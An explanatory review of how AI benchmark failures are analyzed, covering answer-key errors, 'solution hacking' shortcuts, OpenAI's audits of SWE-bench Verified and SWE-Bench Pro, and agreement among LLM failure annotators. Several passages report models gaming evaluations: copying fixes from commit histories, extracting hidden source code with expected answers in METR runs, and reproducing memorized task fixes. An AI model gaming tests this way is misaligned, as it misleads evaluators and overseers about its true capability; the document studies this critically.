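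The mismatch is clearer in *TuringSpace* (2026), an interactive benchmark of spatial intelligence. Some of its tasks require a model to rotate, fold or cut an object mentally, but perception errors caused 35 of the 63 failures on them. A low score on those tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model can't transform objects mentally. Perception errors were also the largest group in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), at 53% of 8,573 failures. But that benchmark covers intuitive visual reasoning, which includes noticing the decisive cue in a scene, so its perception errors are much closer to failures of the skill it is meant to test.

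Researchers can test a diagnosis of a model's failures by removing one source of difficulty at a time. In *What Makes a Gavagai?* (2026), models infer a visual concept from a few examples. In one condition, the models received a correct description of each image's attributes, which removed the need for perception. In another, the models described the images themselves, and a program reasoned perfectly from those descriptions. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored 0.849 with perfect perception and 0.793 with perfect reasoning, so perception limited it at least as much as reasoning did. Reasoning was the larger limit for some other models.

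### Shortcuts that produce no failures

A shortcut that works on every item in a benchmark produces no failures to analyze. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) therefore examined how models reached correct answers to science problems. They define "solution hacking" as reaching the correct final answer while replacing the targeted reasoning, at an essential step, with a shortcut that experts would not accept as a legitimate method for the problem. Such a shortcut may find or check the answer without validly deriving it. An unusual method does not count as solution hacking, nor does trying every possibility if the model shows that it has covered them all.

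Researchers collected 3,528 solutions from eleven models to competition problems and questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Of the answers credited as correct, their detector flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1) as reached through invalid shortcuts. Excluding the flagged answers moves GPT-5.5 from first place, with 48.1% accuracy, to third, with 38.0%, behind Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The accuracy formula for false failures and false passes would not capture these shortcuts, because the final answers are correct.

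The detector is a panel of three language models that vote on each solution, except that no model judges its own. To check it, Ren and colleagues had experts with PhDs label 300 solutions, one expert per solution. The detector agreed with the experts on about 75% of them. It caught 63 of the 103 shortcuts the experts had identified (a recall of 0.61) and also flagged 32 of the 190 solutions they considered sound.

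The rate for any one model could be too high or too low, although Ren and colleagues treat all their rates as lower bounds because the detector missed more shortcuts than it wrongly flagged. About 35% of the solutions in the experts' sample used shortcuts. If a model used them in only 10% of its solutions and the detector's error rates stayed the same, the detector would flag about 21% (0.61 × 10% + 0.17 × 90%). The error rates evidently do vary, since the detector flagged just 2.2% of solutions to easy problems.

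One problem asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated the number's sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until one matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a hack because the model used a numerical search instead of the number-theoretic derivation that they say the problem targets.

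A numerical search is a fault only if the benchmark claims to measure derivation. If it claims to measure whether a model can find correct answers to hard problems, the model did that. Calling the search a fault is also hard to reconcile with Ren and colleagues' own rules, which allow a model to test candidates when that is an accepted method and the check is conclusive. The check is conclusive here because every whole number greater than 1 has only one prime factorization, so once the model has found six primes with the right product, no other set of primes can be correct.

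One model was asked for the maximum length of a tour through 1,038 equally spaced points on a circle. It asserted a formula, checked it for four, six and eight points, and substituted 1,038. The answer is right, but it is weak evidence of mathematical reasoning because three small cases do not establish the formula.

Ren and colleagues accept that the concept applies only where an item is meant to test a derivation. Before they calibrated the detector, it flagged 75.5% of solutions to a set of knowledge questions, where recalling the answer is the intended method. They advise against using the detector on such questions and recommend auditing mixed benchmarks one subject at a time. But if a benchmark's developers never specified which methods count, the experts who label the solutions are effectively deciding what the benchmark measures.

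Ren and colleagues also tested whether models that took shortcuts could have solved the problems without them. They told three models to plan a derivation first and mark each key step as derived or guessed, and allowed them to decline a problem. The share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, and accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%. Accuracy counting only unflagged solutions fell less, from 34.7% to 31.3%, while the models declined 22.5% of the problems. This suggests that the models often could not produce a valid derivation when they avoided the shortcut. On competition mathematics, however, a prompt that asked models to show why their answer had to be correct raised unflagged accuracy from 51.9% to 56.2%. The models had probably taken shortcuts on some of those problems even though they could do the derivation.

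## How current evaluation reports examine failures

No recent survey appears to have counted how many benchmark papers or model reports include an error analysis. The survey of text-generation papers by van Miltenburg and colleagues covers papers only up to 2020. Individual reports from 2026 show how analysts now analyze errors, but not how common the practice is.

These reports differ most in whether the analysts consider that the benchmark may be at fault. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026), a test of quantum field theory, sorts every wrong answer into one of four groups: conceptual errors, calculation errors, use of a familiar textbook result in place of the right one, and failures to follow instructions. All four are types of model error, so a correct answer marked wrong because of a faulty answer key would still count as the model's mistake. Claude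 Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7% on this benchmark, so even a few faulty keys could explain most of the remaining failures.

### Benchmark papers

*KLEAR*, the evaluation of models in Korean, has a category for defective questions. GPT-5.4 read the reasoning behind three Korean models' wrong answers and assigned each answer to one or more of 13 types of failure. By main type, 3,422 answers were knowledge failures, such as misremembering a fact, and 1,736 were application failures, such as stating the right rule but misjudging an exception to it. The other 650 mostly involved defective questions or missing or invalid answers.

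The count of defective questions may be too low. GPT-5.4 compared each response with a solution written by a model that had already seen the answer key. If the key was wrong, that model probably wrote a solution supporting the wrong answer, which would make the failure look like the tested model's mistake rather than a defect in the question.

Knowledge failures are also hard to separate from application failures. *KLEAR* reports a test in which two of the models were given the relevant knowledge and answered 702 of the questions again. The models corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of their misremembered facts. Supplying facts should help much less when a model already knows the rule and misjudges its scope, but the models corrected 75.9% and 78.9% of those errors too. Two people checked GPT-5.4's labels for what 60 of the questions demand, but *KLEAR*'s account of the failure analysis doesn't mention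 a similar check of the failure labels.

Epstein (2026) tested 28 models on *AusClinBench*, a benchmark of 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as which vaccines the government funds. Each model answered every question once unaided and once with the text of the rule. An error that disappeared when the model had the rule counted as a recall failure, and an error in both conditions counted as a reasoning failure.

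In an early version, 168 of 3,042 pairs of answers were reasoning failures. Epstein inspected the items behind most of them and found that the models had often given the right answer in different words. The grader required an exact match, so it rejected "the entire limb" when the key was "entire_limb". Eleven items had such keys. Epstein added a list of options to each and ran the models again. On the nine items converted last, reasoning failures fell from 107 to 16, and every model's overall score rose by 0.3 to 4.8 points.

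Some of that improvement may have come from the options, since recognising an answer is easier than producing one. A program that ignored capitals, dashes, underscores and leading articles accepted only 25 of the 107 failed answers. Most of the others were paraphrases, which a person would have to judge. Having clinicians regrade the original answers would have shown how many were wrongly marked as failures.

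The same sorting method could hide a wrong answer key. One question asks how long an Aboriginal teenager needs preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever without heart disease. Epstein took the answer from a 2017 review, which gave 10 years or until age 21, but since 2020 the Australian guideline has set the minimum at 5 years. Nineteen models were marked wrong for giving the current answer, and eight were marked right for giving the outdated one. The rule supplied in the second condition also came from the 2017 text. A model that gave the right answer unaided and then followed that text would have counted as a recall failure, and Epstein did not inspect those failures. He later corrected the key, but no second clinician has reviewed the keys to the other questions.

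In the corrected version, 684 of 791 failed pairs (86%) were recall failures. This is evidence that the benchmark is valid, because it is meant to measure knowledge of current rules. Some of the supplied texts stated the answer word for word, but recall failures still made up 81% of the failed pairs on the other items.

Answer keys are easier to check when the people who wrote them are available. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. They initially counted several more failures for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra than it had actually made. Consulting the contributors revealed subtle errors in their solutions, and in every such case the model's answer agreed with the corrected solution. The model's final score was 49 out of 50. An automated analysis also found two problems that left a convention open, so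 Chandra and colleagues widened the key to accept the conventions the models had used. False passes are unlikely because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess.

Reading the failures showed that a single mistake can make a model fail several problems. GLM 5.3 solved 26 problems without web search and only 21 with it. The drop came largely from a sign error early in a set of linked problems, so the lower score is poor evidence that web search harms the model.

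Chance also affects which failures a report can examine. *MedPhysBench* (2026), a test of medical physics, reviewed every incorrect calculation from the four models at the top of the scale. It also ran five models twice with the same settings, a day apart. GPT-6 Luna failed 39 of 600 calculations on the first day but only 20 of those 39 on the second, and in 12 of the 20 it gave the same wrong value. A repeated wrong value may reflect a stable misconception or an error in the answer key, but the key is much less likely to explain an error that disappears on the second attempt.

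### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

OpenAI used repeated runs to decide which tasks to audit in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks based on real issues in open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of the issue and edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the edit is correct. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 older tasks and keeping the sound ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes OpenAI's second review, which covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

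The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. The most common fault, in 35.5% of tasks, was narrow tests, which reject working solutions that don't match one particular implementation. One task is to show Python's type hints in diagrams of a program. Its tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails. Another 18.8% had wide tests, which check for behavior that the description doesn't specify. One task describes one bug, a mathematical function that misses a root. Its tests come from a code change that fixed three bugs, so a model that fixes only the one described fails.

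The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, so it comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks. Tests that reject good solutions are probably rarer among those tasks, since o3 consistently solved them, but some of their tests may accept incomplete solutions.

Some of the successes were suspicious too, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software, which suggests it had seen the release notes in training. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the tasks. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description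 for some tasks. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro as well, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which is undated but came out after mid-June 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its coding index by then.

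This time an automated filter chose the tasks, using the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Two reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored the code, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 (public set) |
| Tasks reviewed | 138 | 286 |
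| Judged defective | About 82 | 200 (agents and researcher), 249 (engineers) |
| Share of the benchmark | 16% | 27% or 34% |

The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro overlapped in 74% of cases on what was wrong with a task. This figure is not adjusted for chance agreement. The reviews were also not fully independent, because the engineers, after forming their own opinion, could consult the automated analysis before choosing a label.

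The second audit also counted low-coverage tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers considered low coverage the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The agents may therefore be better at spotting false failures than false passes.

Models can pass some defective tasks. The best models pass 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so at least 105 of the passes must be on tasks the engineers judged defective. Low-coverage tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so they can't account for all of these passes. Models may have guessed the unstated requirements, or the engineers may have been too strict. Some models also cheated by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, which led Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark, according to The Decoder. OpenAI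 withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark and did not name a replacement.

### System cards and outside evaluators

Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, a set of 113 coding tasks, but DeepSWE's tests also reject some good solutions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports how the company tested Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, and describes a review of transcripts from failed DeepSWE runs. The model had sometimes done more than an ambiguous task required, such as checking inputs for errors, and the hidden tests rejected work at least as good as the reference solution. Anthropic doesn't give the number of transcripts or false failures, so readers can't tell how far the reported score of 67.4% understates the model's ability.

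On other benchmarks, Anthropic changed the items or the scoring. Experts rewrote 31 of the 71 problem statements in CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics, because they contained ambiguities, omissions or typos. Ansari and colleagues also found a defective problem in CritPt, which makes the need for corrections more credible. But Anthropic keeps the corrected version internal, so outsiders can't check whether the new wording made the problems easier.

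In ProgramBench, models rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. Anthropic's check on this benchmark relied less on judgment. Anthropic ran the original programs through the hidden tests and excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 0.9. This method works without any model failures to examine, and it can't favour one model's style of answer.

Anthropic also investigated why the model's score on FrontierCode, another coding benchmark, fell when it put in more effort. The model kept getting better at the task itself, but it made more small edits to unrelated files, which the grader counts as failures. Telling the model to be brief reduced these edits, which supports this explanation. Anthropic still reported the score it got without the instruction. That seems right, since FrontierCode is meant to measure whether a change is ready to merge, which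 includes whether it stays within the request.

The same card gives a score of 81.2% on SWE-Bench Pro without discussing defective tasks, although OpenAI's audit may not have been public yet.

Deciding what counts as a pass can matter even more for outside evaluators. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person takes, that the model completes half the time. In some runs the model cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Leaving out those runs gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

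METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removes all the data for several long tasks, and counting those runs as failures assumes that the model couldn't have done the tasks without cheating. METR also doesn't report how many runs involved cheating, who judged them or how often the judges agreed. Because the estimates differ so much, those details would help readers decide how much weight to give each estimate.

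### Failures sorted by language models

Reading long transcripts is slow, so several teams have used language models to sort them. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), experts developed categories by reading complete runs of AI research agents, and a model then applied them to all 800 runs. For *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two panels of three people labelled 182 failed runs, which gave the researchers labels they could test a model against. For *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), two models from different companies labelled 150 runs. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) had a model sort about 7,000 failures from 83 models on 35 datasets.

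The agreement figures in these papers measure different things. In the table, a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

| Work | Who agreed with whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | People with each other, after five rounds on a sample of 50 runs | Kappa 0.85 |
| *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* | A model with people | Kappa 0.51 |
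| *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* | Two models with each other | Disagreed on 74 of 150 runs |
| Ashury-Tahan and colleagues | A second model with the first model's labels | 92% |

The 0.85 shows that trained people can apply the categories consistently, which is necessary for judging a model's labels but doesn't show that the labels are right. The 0.51 tests that directly, and it is low enough that many labels could be wrong. It also depended on the wording of the instructions. For runs that failed by running out of time, kappa was 0.48 with one version but 0 with a more elaborate version, because the model then never chose that category.

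The 92% comes from a much easier test. The second model chose the better fit between the assigned label and another drawn at random, so guessing would have scored 50%. It would usually choose a roughly suitable label over an irrelevant one, even if a third label would have been best. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compared their results for GPT-4o on one benchmark with an earlier human analysis and found similar shares in each category, but the two analyses could still disagree about individual failures.

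Their main finding about validity therefore needs human checking. On three hard reasoning benchmarks, about 44% of errors were only weakly related to reasoning, such as miscalculating, miscounting or leaving out a required element. If the labels are accurate, low scores on those benchmarks are weaker evidence of poor reasoning than they appear. However, none of the 17 categories covers wrong answer keys or defective questions, so some of these errors may be faults in the benchmarks.

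The instructions for sorting failures can also distort the counts. In *CocoaBench* (2026), a test of digital agents, a model sorted failures using shortened transcripts without screenshots. The researchers told it to include any category that partly matched, which probably inflated the count for every category. Fewer than 0.5% of the runs fell under "other", but this is weak evidence that the categories are complete because the model was told to accept partial matches.

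High agreement between annotators doesn't rule out a faulty benchmark, because they can agree that an agent chose a poor code repair without having checked whether the tests would accept a good one. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites an earlier study in which people sorted 150 failures on SWE-bench Verified by the stage at which the agent went wrong, with high agreement (kappas of 0.72 to 0.77). For its own analysis of file-system and database tasks, *Grounded but Not Immune* used an AI coding agent to read every failed run. All 14 resulting categories describe mistakes by the agent.

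*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* uses a better order, in which annotators first decide whether the agent, the grader or the task was at fault, as in the physics audit. People reviewed all 74 runs on which the two model reviewers disagreed, along with 30 on which they agreed. Checking runs where they agreed is important because automated reviewers can miss the same fault. When the *KLEAR* researchers generated new questions, people found defects in 49 of the 301 they examined, all of which had passed every automated check.
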